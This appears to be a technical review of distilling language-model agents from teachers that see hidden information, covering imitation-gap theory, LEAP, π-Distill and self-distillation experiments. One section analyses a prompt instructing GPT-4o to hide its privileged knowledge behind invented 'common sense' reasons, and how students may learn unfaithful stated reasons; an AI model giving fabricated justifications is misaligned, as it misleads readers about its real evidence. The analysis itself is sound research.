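When Yu and Gorlla replaced every hint with a generic statement that the mistake was conceptual, the student improved by 3.36 points, compared with 3.03 with the real hints. Using a model six times as large to write the hints did not materially improve the result. The answer may still have mattered, because the method uses it to find the wrong step. A modest benefit from better hints would also be hard to detect, because the test set has only 238 problems and three points is about seven of them.

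The teacher's capability also matters. In a small robotics test in *HINT-WAM* (2026), a teacher built on a weaker model lowered the student's success rate from 55.0% to 47.5%, even though the teacher had information from later in the run. *HINT-WAM* therefore builds the teacher from the student's own starting model.

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) notes that when the teacher and the student share a model, a larger model improves both the teacher's use of the hidden information and the student's ability to learn from the resulting corrections. This makes the two effects hard to separate.

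### Hindsight as the extra information

Answers and hidden states aren't always available, but every run has later events. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these events to train agents that operate phone apps. Suppose the task is to turn on a setting called Soft Wrap. The screen shows menus named Edit and View, but not which one contains the setting. The next screenshot reveals this because it shows the open menu.

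The teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the next screenshot. Training uses the teacher's scores only where the student chose a wrong action and the teacher's predictions match the recorded correct action.

The teacher and student are the same model, so the researchers could measure the value of the hidden information by taking the screenshot away. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 47.1%. Adding extra attempts and a teacher without the screenshot raised this to 49.6%, and showing the teacher the screenshot raised it to 52.7%. The screenshot accounts for more than half of the total gain. However, each decision in training starts from the history of a recorded successful run, so this experiment doesn't test whether the student can recover from its own mistakes.

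Other methods work on runs the agent produced itself. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) and *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) add the environment's response to the teacher's prompt before the teacher scores the action that caused it. In ALFWorld, the response may be only "Nothing happens." *AHEAD* (2026) points out that this signals a failure without showing what the agent should have done, so it has a language model read each failed run and write hints, such as telling the agent to look for the object on a particular dining table first.

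#### A comparison of hindsight and demonstrations

*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of information using the same 4B student. The teacher is again a copy of the student and scores the student's original actions. In the most successful version, the student reads its finished run and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher then sees the diagnosis for the turn it is scoring, but none of the student's later actions. The table gives success rates on WebShop and on the shop tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark similar to τ²-bench.

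| What the teacher saw | τ-bench shop | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| Another model's successful run | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| Whether the student's run succeeded | 28.2% | 33.9% |
| The environment's response to the action | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| The diagnosis | 33.9% | 63.1% |
| The diagnosis, the response and the outcome | 34.9% | 68.8% |

The student did worse than with no training when its teacher saw a complete successful run, even though such a run contains the most detailed information about how to do the task. A 30B student showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues argue that the teacher favored actions that matched the run, which came from another model, even when they made no sense in the student's situation.

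In one τ-bench run, the agent invented a customer's name and looked it up instead of asking for it. The environment replied that it couldn't find the user. A teacher that saw only this reply disagreed mainly with the invented name, while a teacher that saw the diagnosis disagreed with the decision to do a lookup. Across all turns where the agent used the wrong tool, adding the diagnosis raised the share of the disagreement that fell on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%.

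One of the researchers checked 75 of the diagnoses and judged 59% correct, 9% partly correct and 32% wrong or useless. When the same diagnoses were used for relabeling, with the student imitating the corrected actions, it reached only 29.1% on τ-bench and 46.7% on WebShop. Liu and colleagues attribute these low results to wrong corrections becoming targets, whereas a wrong diagnosis only influences the scores for one turn.

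All of this information came from the student's own model and its environment, so the gains didn't require a more capable teacher. They weren't much larger than the gains from reinforcement learning, which reached 33.2% and 65.0%. The clearer advantage was efficiency, since the diagnoses needed one run per task instead of eight and about half the computing time on τ-bench.

*SD-Search* (2026) uses the student's other attempts at the same question, each labeled correct or incorrect, as hindsight for the teacher. It finds that including the full attempts reveals the answer to the teacher.

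#### A hint at the faulty turn in a commercial model

The company Cursor reports using a similar method to train a coding model for its product. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and carries on. One bad call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning does little to correct it.

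Cursor instead inserts a hint at that turn, such as a reminder listing the available tools. The model with the hint then acts as the teacher for on-policy distillation on that turn only. Cursor used such hints for tool errors, coding style and communication.

This shows that the method is practical in a large commercial training run. Cursor doesn't publish a comparison without the hints, so their effect on the model's performance is unknown. The wording of the hint also suggests that the agent already had the list of tools, in which case the hint mostly drew its attention to information it had overlooked.

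### Advice for an agent that stays unchanged

Hindsight can also help without changing the agent. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026), the student is a small separate model, called an advisor, that writes advice for the agent. The method, HSAD, first runs the agent on each training task with several strategies and grades the results. A teacher with access to the runs, grades and correct answers then selects the advice that would have helped, mostly from fixed lists. The advisor learns to predict this advice from the task alone. In use, the agent receives the advisor's advice in its prompt.

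Koyluoglu tested HSAD on a financial research agent that Samaya runs in production. On 220 questions written by experts, the agent met 52.9% of the grading criteria without advice and 56.6% with it. Running the agent at a higher effort setting instead gave 56.0% and cost $1.81 per question, compared with $1.14 for the agent with advice. In a separate test with the teacher's own advice, removing the general directions, such as to cover every company named in the question, eliminated the whole gain.

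The improvement on WebShop was larger but depended less on hidden information. A 4B agent completed 3.8% of purchases perfectly without advice and 23.2% with it. The agent lost most of its credit by missing options, such as choosing the right shirt in the wrong size. Advice that only repeated the required options from the customer's request, which a simple text-matching rule can extract, raised the rate to 19.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from pointing out facts the agent could already read.

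On BIRD, a benchmark of questions that require database queries, the missing facts were harder to supply. Choosing the best recorded strategy for each question would have added 20.1 points. When Koyluoglu ran those strategies again, they added only 11.3, presumably because some had succeeded by luck the first time. The trained advisor added 3.1. The most useful advice is about which tables and columns a query needs, but the advisor is given only the question and a short note about it. It isn't given the database's structure, so it often has to guess what the teacher knew.

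## Why a student cannot copy choices that depend on hidden information

Suppose two households look the same from the middle of the room, but the mug is on the shelf in one and in a drawer in the other. A teacher that can see the hidden state labels the step "go to the shelf" in the first household and "go to the drawer" in the second. The student has the same history in both, so it can't match both labels, however large it is and however long it trains.

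### The student learns an average

Let h be the student's history, r the privileged information, and q(a | h, r) the probability that the informed teacher gives to action a. The best a student can do under the usual training loss, −log π(a | h), is to copy

q̄(a | h) = Σᵣ P(r | h) × q(a | h, r),

where P(r | h) is the probability of each possible r given the history. In words, the student learns the teacher's choices averaged over everything the hidden information could be. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved this for agents that imitate better-informed teachers, mostly in navigation tasks. Hossain and colleagues prove the same result for a language model whose teacher is a copy of itself that has read the solution.

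The proof splits the student's average divergence from the informed teacher into two parts:

Σᵣ P(r | h) × KL(q(· | h, r) ‖ π) = KL(q̄ ‖ π) + Σᵣ P(r | h) × KL(q(· | h, r) ‖ q̄).

Training can bring the first part to zero by making π equal to q̄. The second part doesn't contain π, so no student can reduce it. It equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden information r, which measures how much an observer who knows the history would learn about r from the action. It is zero only if the teacher would act the same way whatever r was.

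### An average that helps

Suppose the mug is on the shelf in 60% of households, on the countertop in 30% and in the drawer in 10%. The informed teacher always goes straight to the mug. A student that copies the teacher's average behavior therefore chooses where to look first in the same proportions. If its history shows that the shelf is empty, the teacher's labels in that state are 75% countertop and 25% drawer.

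This student finds the mug on its first look with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%, on its second with probability 36% and on its third with probability 18%, for an average of 1.72 looks. Searching from the likeliest place to the least likely is best and averages 1.5 looks, while a random order averages 2. So imitation gets the student more than halfway from random search to the best search, even though the teacher never searches. A student that always takes its most likely action, instead of sampling, would search in the best order.

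Choudhury and Sodhi attribute most of LEAP's advantage over GPT-4o in ALFWorld to this kind of learning. GPT-4o also looks in likely places first, but it learned which places are likely from internet text, which may not match where the game puts objects. LEAP's corrections reflect where the game actually puts them.

### An average that fails

Suppose the agent faces two doors. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1, and each is equally likely to be the good door. The agent can first read a note that identifies the good door, which reduces its reward by 0.1. The informed teacher already has this information, so it opens the good door without reading the note. Its labels are "left" half the time and "right" half the time. A student that learns these frequencies opens a door at random and earns 0 on average, whereas reading the note first would earn it 0.9. Always taking the most likely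 action doesn't help, because the student still has no information about which door is good.

Imitation works when the average of the teacher's choices is itself a sensible way to act without the hidden information. This is true in the mug search, where the average is to look in likely places, but not for the doors, where it is to open one at random. The size of the irreducible part of the loss does not show whether imitation will work, since it is 0.90 for the first look in the mug search and only 0.69 for the doors.

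In an example from Weihs and colleagues, copying the teacher's average choice wastes time instead of money. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with its goal at one end, and can see only one square ahead. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks there. Until the student sees an end, half of its labels are "left" and half are "right", so it wanders at random. If each end is 10 squares away, this takes 91 steps on average, compared with 19 for picking a direction and turning back if it is wrong.

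In a harsher version of the door task, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code that stays the same in every run. Of the remaining doors, one gives a reward of 2 and the others give −2, and the good one changes from run to run. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it. Without that knowledge, the student does best by learning the code for a reward of 1. Students trained only by imitation scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and combining it with imitation scored −0.17 because the student first had to unlearn the habit of opening the other doors.

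Realistic navigation shows a similar effect. In a simulated home where the agent had to find a given type of object, imitation alone succeeded 13.6% of the time and reinforcement learning alone 31.6%. When the agent was given the coordinates of its destination, the two methods performed similarly, at 76.7% and 79.0%.

### Why more relabeling does not repair it

Relabeling adds labels in the states the student reaches, but in the doors example the student needs to learn to read the note in the first state, and the teacher always labels that state with a door. More rounds only give a more accurate estimate that each door is right half the time. If the student happens to read the note in some run, the teacher's next label is the door given in the note, so the student can learn to follow the note, but not to read it in the first place. A stronger teacher with the same information wouldn't help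 either, because this one already acts perfectly.

Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call such teachers "impossibly good" in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, because no student without the teacher's information can match its results. The paper gives conditions the teacher must meet before a student can learn the best policy possible without that information from the teacher's advice alone. When these conditions aren't met, the paper's method also uses the environment's reward.

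On-policy distillation changes the average but doesn't solve the problem. It minimizes the reverse divergence, so the best student follows the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities across the values of r, rescaled to sum to one. This favors actions to which the teacher gives a reasonable probability whatever r is. Suppose the informed teacher gives the right door 98% and the wrong door and the note 1% each. A student trained on labels reads the note 1% of the time. The geometric mean raises that to 4.8%, so the student still guesses a door about 95% of the time.

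ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, decides at each state how much to imitate. A helper model learns purely by imitation from what the student can see, so it approximates the average q̄. The imitation loss then gets the weight

w = exp(−k × d),

where d is the divergence between the teacher and the helper and k is a constant. The loss from reinforcement learning gets the weight 1 − w. At the two doors, d is log 2, so with k = 4 the weight on imitation is 1/16, and the reward mostly decides whether to read the note. After the agent reads the note, the helper agrees with the teacher, w is close to 1, and imitation teaches the agent to open the right door.

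ADVISOR earned the maximum score of 1 on the harsher door task and reached 88.2% when the agent knew its destination. In the object search it reached 29.9%, slightly below reinforcement learning alone. These agents saw grids and images, and applying the method to language models requires a reward that a weak agent can sometimes earn.

### When the history reveals enough

The gap can close during a run if the student finds out what the teacher knows. Suppose the student chooses a door 50 times and the good door stays the same. The first payoff shows which door is good, and from then on the history contains everything the teacher's choice depends on. A student that imitates the teacher earns 0 on average from its first door and 1 from each of the other 49. The teacher earns 50, so the gap is only 0.02 per step.

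Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study the general case in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They assume that the history eventually reveals the hidden information and that the teacher can recover from the student's early mistakes. Under these conditions, a student that learns from states it reached itself eventually gets as much reward per step as the teacher. Their bound on how far this student falls short of the teacher depends only on the errors that remain late in the run, whereas the bound for behavior cloning adds up all the errors from the start and, for some problems, cannot be improved. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden information that changes during a run.

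In the teacher's runs, an early action is good evidence about the hidden information, because the teacher used that information to choose it. A cloned student learns this pattern, so it also treats its own early actions as evidence, even though they were guesses.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with five levers, of which one is right. Say the teacher pulls the right lever 90% of the time, and after each pull a signal says whether the lever was right, with 80% accuracy. The student pulls a lever at random and the signal says it was wrong. The correct probability that it was right after all is

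0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.8) = 6%.

The cloned student also counts the pull itself as evidence, as if the teacher had made it:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.8) = 69%.

If the student pulls the same lever again and gets the same bad signal, its confidence rises to 95%. In the paper's simulations, such cloned students settled on a random lever and were still pulling it after 2,000 steps, so they were right in a fifth of the runs. Students that correctly interpreted their own actions matched the teacher wherever the signal carried any information. Cloning also worked with other settings for the teacher and the signal, but small changes to these settings could make it work or fail.

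The same researchers trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the teacher could see. Students trained by behavior cloning performed worse when given the last five steps of history, while students trained with DAgger lost little performance and eventually predicted the teacher's actions better.

When the teacher has hidden information, relabeling has another advantage over cloning besides covering more states. An informed teacher's recorded runs contain no failed searches, so a cloned student may learn to assume that wherever it is heading is right. Relabeling the student's own runs provides labels for states where it has looked in the wrong place and has to look elsewhere. But the student still has to reach states that reveal the hidden information. Searching always reveals some of it, since every look rules out a place, but the student learns what is in the note only if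 it chooses to read it.

### How irreducible the gap is for language models

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, apply the same split of the loss to a model that teaches itself using a reference solution. They conclude that the student cannot eliminate the gap, regardless of its capacity. They trained an 8B model on reasoning problems with images. When the teacher was a different model with no extra information, its divergence from the student fell steadily. When the teacher was an informed copy of the student, the divergence dropped briefly and then stayed near its starting level. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then declined.

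The theory predicts the plateau but does not by itself explain the decline. The irreducible part of the loss does not depend on the student, so its average contribution to the updates is zero. Yang and colleagues point out that each update uses only a few problems, so it also depends on the peculiarities of those problems' reference solutions. Early in training, the student still has a lot to learn from the teacher's average choices, which outweighs this noise. Once the student is close to that average, the updates are mostly noise, and they argue that the student begins to learn links between particular questions and their solutions.

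The experiments partly support this account. At the end of training, the self-taught model averaged 52.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% before training and 53.9% after reinforcement learning. In separate experiments in *CEPO* (2026), self-taught models scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. But Yang and colleagues, following earlier work, trained the self-taught model with a learning rate ten times the one used for reinforcement learning, which could also make a model improve quickly and then get worse.

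In their own method, RLSD, the outcome determines whether the tokens in a run become more or less likely, and the informed teacher determines only how much each token's probability changes. RLSD reached 56.2%, so the teacher's information was still useful when the student didn't try to match the teacher's choices.

"Irreducible" also means something different for a mathematics problem than for a mug. Nothing in the student's first observation determines where the mug is, but the answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, and a better student can work it out. Yang and colleagues treat the reference solution as uncertain from the student's point of view, partly because there are several ways to solve most problems. Uncertainty about which way the reference solution uses remains for any student, but the rest should shrink as the student improves.

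Hossain and colleagues found signs of this. The content of the reference solution accounted for 29.6% of the divergence between teacher and student with a 1.7B model and 17.3% with a 4B model. Most of the rest came from differences in prompt format. The benefit of ordinary self-distillation also shrank with larger models, from 3.05 points at 1.7B to 1.98 at 4B and 0.14 at 8B.

OASIS addresses this problem by training only on student attempts that reached the right answer, where the informed teacher has little advantage. It improved all three models by 3.2 to 3.8 points. The obvious drawback for relabeling is that OASIS discards the failed attempts, which contain most of the mistakes a student could learn to recover from.

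### What the gap costs

Choudhury and Sodhi include the gap in a version of DAgger's guarantee. Let J be the total reward in a run of H steps. After N rounds of LEAP, at least one of the students satisfies

J(student)/H ≥ J(teacher)/H − u × (g + e).

J(teacher)/H is the informed teacher's average reward per step when it acts alone, and u is again recoverability, the largest loss of reward that one wrong action can cause.

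The realizability gap, g, measures how far the teacher's choices are from the closest ones possible without its hidden information. The distance in each state is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. This distance is averaged over the steps of a run, and g is the largest such average over all the ways an agent might reach its states.

The last term, e, is the regret, the extra distance from the teacher that remains because training hasn't yet found the best student. It shrinks as N grows.

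The derivation has three steps:

1. As in the proof for DAgger, the difference in total reward is a sum over the states the student reaches. Each state contributes the loss from taking the student's action there instead of the teacher's, with the teacher acting afterward.
2. No single loss exceeds u, so each state contributes at most u times the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
3. DAgger finds a student whose average distance from the teacher is at most that of the best possible student plus e. The best student's distance is at most g.

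Dividing by H gives the bound. It is DAgger's u × H × ε with the error rate ε split into g and e, of which more rounds can reduce only e.

The choice between the two doors can be treated as a single step. The teacher earns 1, the wrong door earns 2 less than the right one, and the teacher's and student's probabilities differ by 0.5 on each door, so g = 1. With no regret, the bound is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, while the student actually earns 0. The bound is loose because it counts the misplaced 50% twice, once as missing from the right door and once as extra on the wrong door. It also compares the student only with the teacher, so it doesn't show that reading the note would earn 0.9.

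Giving the teacher more privileged information usually raises its own reward and can make recovery easier, but it also increases g. A large g is tolerable when mistakes are minor, as in the mug search, but can cancel the information's entire benefit when they are serious.

### Limiting how far the teacher departs from an uninformed one

The bound suggests using a teacher that is better than an uninformed one but still possible to imitate. Choudhury and Sodhi define a constrained teacher, c, as the policy closest to the informed teacher q among those within a fixed distance δ of the same teacher without the information, p:

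minimize KL(c ‖ q) subject to KL(c ‖ p) ≤ δ.

The student is assumed to be able to represent p, since p uses only the history. A standard inequality limits the sum of absolute differences between c and p to √(2δ), so the realizability gap can't exceed that either. A smaller δ shrinks the gap, but it also lowers the reward the constrained teacher can earn and may make mistakes harder to recover from. The best δ balances these effects.

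To solve the problem, one adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ and minimizes KL(c ‖ q) + λ × KL(c ‖ p). The solution is a weighted geometric mean, scaled to add up to one:

c(a) ∝ q(a)^(1/(1+λ)) × p(a)^(λ/(1+λ)).

Suppose the informed teacher gives two actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the uninformed teacher gives them (0.2, 0.8). With λ = 1, both exponents are one half. The square roots of 0.9 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.8 are 0.424 and 0.283, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.4).

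The paper leaves out the division of the exponents by 1 + λ and prints the solution as q × p^λ, which would give (0.69, 0.31). The difference matters more when λ is large, because the correct formula then approaches the uninformed teacher's distribution, as the constraint requires, while the printed one puts all the probability on that teacher's most likely action.

A constrained teacher can help even in the door example, provided that the uninformed teacher is likely to read the note. Suppose the uninformed teacher gives reading the note a probability of 90% and each door 5%, while the informed teacher gives the note 1%, the right door 98% and the wrong door 1%. The constrained teacher then reads the note 28% of the time with λ = 1 and 68% of the time with λ = 3, so its labels include reading the note, which the informed teacher's labels almost never do.

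Choudhury and Sodhi could not compute this mixture because they didn't have GPT-4o's full token probabilities. LEAP approximates it by instructing the teacher not to reveal the hidden information. To test the trade-off, they wrote five prompts that allowed increasing use of the information and trained a student for one round with each. In new ALFWorld households, the middle prompt produced LEAP's score of 91%, the most restrictive one 73.1%, and the most permissive one only 5.2%, far below the student's score before this training. The corrections from the most permissive prompt named the right action, but their written reasons included facts the student could not know.

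*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of geometric mean for a model that teaches itself, but mixes the informed teacher with the student instead of with an uninformed teacher. The mixture moves toward the student wherever their predictions differ greatly, on the assumption that large differences reflect the hidden information. This improved accuracy on science questions by up to 4.2% over earlier methods. The assumption is riskier for agents, since a large difference can also mean that the student has made a mistake. That is probably why giving less weight to large differences hurt performance on ScienceWorld in the OG-OPD experiments.

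### Training the teacher and the student together

A constrained teacher stays fixed while the student learns. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, instead train the teacher to act in ways the student can follow. In their method, π-Distill, one model plays both roles. As the teacher T, it has the privileged information in its prompt, and as the student S, it does not. The teacher's objective is

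average reward of T's runs − β × KL(T ‖ S),

so it has to succeed while staying close to what the student would do. The student learns from the same runs. It becomes more likely to take the actions in runs with high rewards, and it pays the same penalty for its distance from the teacher. A weight α combines the two objectives:

α × teacher's objective + (1 − α) × student's objective.

Only the student trains directly when α = 0, and only the teacher when α = 1. The student still changes when α = 1 because the two share all their parameters.

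In the two-door example, the penalty could change the teacher's behavior. If the teacher always opens the right door immediately, the student gives each door a probability of one half, and the distance between teacher and student is log 2, or 0.69. The teacher's objective is then 1 − 0.69β. If both read the note first, they act identically and the objective is 0.9, so reading the note is better for the teacher whenever β is above about 0.14. The teacher will learn to do this only if training finds the better solution, which requires the model to read the note at least occasionally to begin with.

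π-Distill takes its runs from the teacher, so the student trains mostly on states that an informed agent reaches. The same paper tests an on-policy variant in which the student acts, with the objective

average reward of S's runs − β × KL(S ‖ T).

This variant is closer to relabeling because the informed teacher scores the student's actions in states the student reached, including those that follow its mistakes. But the variant doesn't train the teacher directly.

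#### Three kinds of information

Penaloza and colleagues wanted to learn from strong commercial models, which often show their actions but hide their reasoning. They used successful runs from DeepSeek V3.1, a model whose reasoning is open, so that they could also compare π-Distill with training on the full reasoning. For each task, they turned the shortest successful run into one of three kinds of information:

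- the tools the model called, in order, with all the details it entered
- the names of the tools only
- a hint, written by the model in training, that summarizes the successful run

The methods were tested on the shop tasks of τ-bench and on Travel Planner, in which an agent uses tools to plan a trip that meets a list of requirements. The table gives the percentage scores on new tasks, averaged over three training runs.

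| Training | Travel Planner, 4B | Travel Planner, 8B | τ-bench shop, 4B | τ-bench shop, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 23.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.1 | 27.5 | 15.2 | 23.9 |
| Cloning of actions, then reinforcement learning | 23.3 | 31.3 | 17.6 | 23.5 |
| Cloning of actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 26.4 | 32.3 | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| On-policy variant | 29.8 | 37.5 | 23.1 | 27.3 |
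| π-Distill, student only (α = 0) | 28.5 | 40.7 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| π-Distill, both (α = 0.5) | 33.8 | 41.1 | 22.6 | 30.6 |
| π-Distill, teacher only (α = 1) | 28.2 | 44.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

Given the same access to actions but not reasoning, π-Distill beat reinforcement learning in every column, whether or not cloning came first. Its advantage over cloning with the full reasoning is clear only on Travel Planner with the 8B model, where the best version led by nearly 12 points. On τ-bench, its leads of about two points are no larger than the variation between training runs. The conference abstract of *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* accordingly describes the method as "matching or outperforming" the standard approach. The informed methods also had an advantage because the researchers could choose the kind of information that worked best for each.

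With the 8B model, the on-policy variant scored below all three versions of π-Distill. The methods also differ in how they train the teacher, so this result doesn't show that training on the teacher's states is better.

#### Usefulness and distance

Penaloza and colleagues then looked for ways to predict which information would work. Before training, they measured how much the information raised the model's score on the training tasks and how much it changed the model's behavior.

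For π-Distill, a larger initial distance generally went with a lower final score, as one would expect if the student cannot follow choices that depend heavily on hidden information. The details depended on α:

- When only the student trained, it did best with information that was useful and caused little distance. With the 8B model on Travel Planner, some information lowered the model's score at first, and the student gained almost nothing from it.
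- When only the teacher trained, it could learn to use information that had been unhelpful at first. But if the distance was very small to begin with, as with tool names on τ-bench, the teacher learned to ignore the information and ended up below ordinary reinforcement learning.
- Training both was the safest choice. It was the worst version in only one of 16 comparisons.

For the on-policy variant, the amount of information given to the teacher mattered more than the distance between teacher and student. The full list of tool calls usually worked best, even though it moved the teacher furthest from the student. But for the 8B model on τ-bench, the full list gave the worst result because the distance was so large.

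The penalty on distance was also useful in itself. Some value of β above zero gave the best result in 17 of the 21 settings the researchers tested, and the penalty mattered most when the teacher was training. Penaloza and colleagues caution that they observed how usefulness and distance varied across kinds of information but did not change one while holding the other fixed. They tested three kinds of information and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so these patterns can guide what to try first but may not hold for larger agents.

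## Leaked answers and invented reasons in the corrections

A written correction usually contains a reason as well as an action, and the student trains on both. If the teacher has hidden information, the reason can do harm even when the action is right.

Suppose the student has to find a kettle, and only the teacher knows that it is on the second stove burner. The student is opening drawers one by one, and the teacher corrects this to going to the stove. That is the right action, but three things can still go wrong.

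The correction may leak the fact by including in its reason that the kettle is on the second burner, although nothing in the student's history shows this.

The correction may instead contain an invented reason, for example that people usually keep kettles on the stove. This reason leaks nothing and sounds sensible, but the teacher actually chose the stove because its prompt contained the kettle's location.

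After training, the student may also show false certainty. For example, in a new household it might write that the kettle is on the second burner and go there, although it has no information about where the kettle is.

Comparing a correction with the student's history can reveal a leaked fact, but not a convincing invented reason, because that reason is consistent with the history. False certainty appears only in the trained student's behavior, and it can arise without any written reasons. In the five-lever experiment, the cloned students copied only actions, yet they treated their own guesses as evidence.

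### How openly the teacher uses what it knows

Choudhury and Sodhi compared five prompts that differed in how openly GPT-4o could use the hidden state. The second prompt told GPT-4o to use the information "sparingly", while the fourth told it to "feel free to include" it.

The student did best with the middle prompt and collapsed to 5.2%, or 7 of 134 tasks, with the most permissive one.

In the paper's own example, which also involves a kettle, GPT-4o chose the wrong action under the most restrictive prompt, though it gave a reason the student could have written itself. Under the most permissive prompt, it chose the right action but revealed the location in its reason. Under the middle prompt, it chose the right action and explained that kettles are likely to be on stove burners.

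Choudhury and Sodhi conclude that whether the student can imitate a correction matters more than whether it is the best action. The results fit this, since the student still improved when the teacher held back too much information, but revealing too much ruined its performance. But the prompts changed the actions and the reasons together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

The reasons in the corrections probably caused most of the collapse. Copying a teacher that goes straight to each object would teach the student where objects tend to be, which helps in ALFWorld. But the student writes its reason before its action, so if it has learned to begin by stating where the object is, it has to make up a location and then act on it. Even so, a student that guessed and kept looking should find more than 5% of the objects, so it may also have stopped searching properly. Training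 on the same actions with the reasons deleted would show how much of the collapse the reasons caused.

### Reasons that conceal their source

LEAP's standard prompt includes an instruction meant to prevent leaks: "Do NOT include any information from your privileged state in the improved reasons". If the privileged state shows that the object is somewhere other than where the student is looking, GPT-4o is supposed to "use common sense rationale to guide the student". One suggested phrase is that an item "is often found in such places".

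The prompt therefore lets GPT-4o use the hidden state to choose an action, but requires it to justify the action using only what the student has observed. This prevents leaked facts by having GPT-4o invent reasons. The reasons GPT-4o added to LEAP's recorded demonstrations are invented in a similar way, because they explain choices it did not make.

An invented reason can still be useful to the student. If kettles are usually on stoves, the student learns a true rule. The student has no hidden information, so when it later writes that kettles are usually on stoves and goes to a stove, the rule may be its actual reason for going, even though it wasn't the teacher's.

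The teacher's reasons become misleading when the object is somewhere less typical. Suppose the kettle is on the stove in 70% of households and in a cabinet in 30%. In the first group, the teacher writes that kettles are usually on the stove. In the second, it writes that they are usually in cabinets. The student's history is the same in both, so the student learns to give the cabinet reason in 30% of its runs. Its choices of where to look match the true frequencies, but it describes a 30% chance as the usual case. Anyone reading its reasons would misjudge how strong its evidence is. If the kettle is in the bathtub, the teacher has to give a false reason for looking there.

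A student trained this way might also learn a general habit of finding reasons to fit a choice. Choudhury and Sodhi measured how many tasks the student solved and how many actions it took, but neither figure shows whether its stated reasons determined its actions.

One direct test would be to replace the student's written reason before it acts and see whether its action changes. Another would be to put the kettle's location in the trained student's prompt and check whether its written reason cites that information. Both tests would need a comparison student trained on reasons from a teacher with no hidden information, because the reasons language models write may not match the actual causes of their actions even without this training.

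### What a reference solution adds

In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores the student's tokens and writes no explanations, so it can't invent reasons. Hidden information can still reach the student through the scores. In 2026, several groups tried to find out how much gets through when the teacher is a copy of the student that can see a reference solution. The reference clearly affects what the model can do while reading it, since it let a small model recover from failed solutions 77% of the time. It is less clear that the student improves because of the reference's content.

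Another possible cause is a difference in mode. Many recent models can either reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly. A common setup pairs a thinking-mode teacher with a student that answers directly. This teacher's token probabilities differ from the student's even without a reference, so the student may just be learning to reason more. If both use the same mode and neither has a reference, they are identical at the start and the student has nothing to learn.

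To separate these effects, researchers replace the correct solution with something less informative:

- Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, used the answer alone or the solution to a different problem. Teacher and student were in the same mode.
- Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared the correct solution with a different problem's solution for a direct-mode teacher, and with no reference for a thinking-mode teacher.
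- Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, wrote up 5,319 problems in six ways, from the bare answer to a complete record of the reasoning. They compared each version with no reference.
- *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* compared full solutions with bare answers and several kinds of hint.

All of these experiments use problems with a single checkable answer, mostly in mathematics, and none of them tests agents. The table shows how many percentage points each student gained or lost in mathematics compared with the untrained model.

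| Experiment | Correct solution | Answer only | Another problem's solution | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, five models, same mode | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | – |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, direct teacher | +23.9 | – | +32.0 | – |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, thinking teacher | +23.8 | – | – | +24.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B, thinking teacher | +3.1 | +2.4 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
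| *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, 8B, thinking teacher | +4.5 | +4.6 | – | – |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. Shrestha and Tessier's gains are large partly because they tested students that answered directly, and the untrained model does much worse that way than it can in thinking mode.

#### Gains without the correct solution

Shrestha and Tessier report the strongest evidence against the reference. With a direct-mode teacher, using the solution to a different problem as the reference scored eight points higher than using the correct solution. With a thinking-mode teacher, removing the reference made almost no difference. They trained each student only once, so the differences between students are partly due to chance.

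Li and colleagues went further and gave the teacher wrong answers. In a 1.7B model, training raised the average score from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher was given correct answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% when it was given two kinds of wrong answer. In a 7B model from another family, training lowered the score from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers, and to 58.9% and 56.9% with wrong ones.

The 7B model got worse by about as much when the teacher's prompt contained wrong answers as when it contained correct ones. Because a student can't learn a shortcut to the right answer from a wrong one, something about the prompt other than leakage must explain most of the decline, at least in that model.

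The answer also barely changed the teacher's predictions. Across ten models, the most likely next token was the same with and without the answer 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the full solution. Yet training with the answer alone did the most harm in the table, so how much a reference changes the teacher's predictions is a poor guide to its effect on the student.

#### Gains from the correct solution

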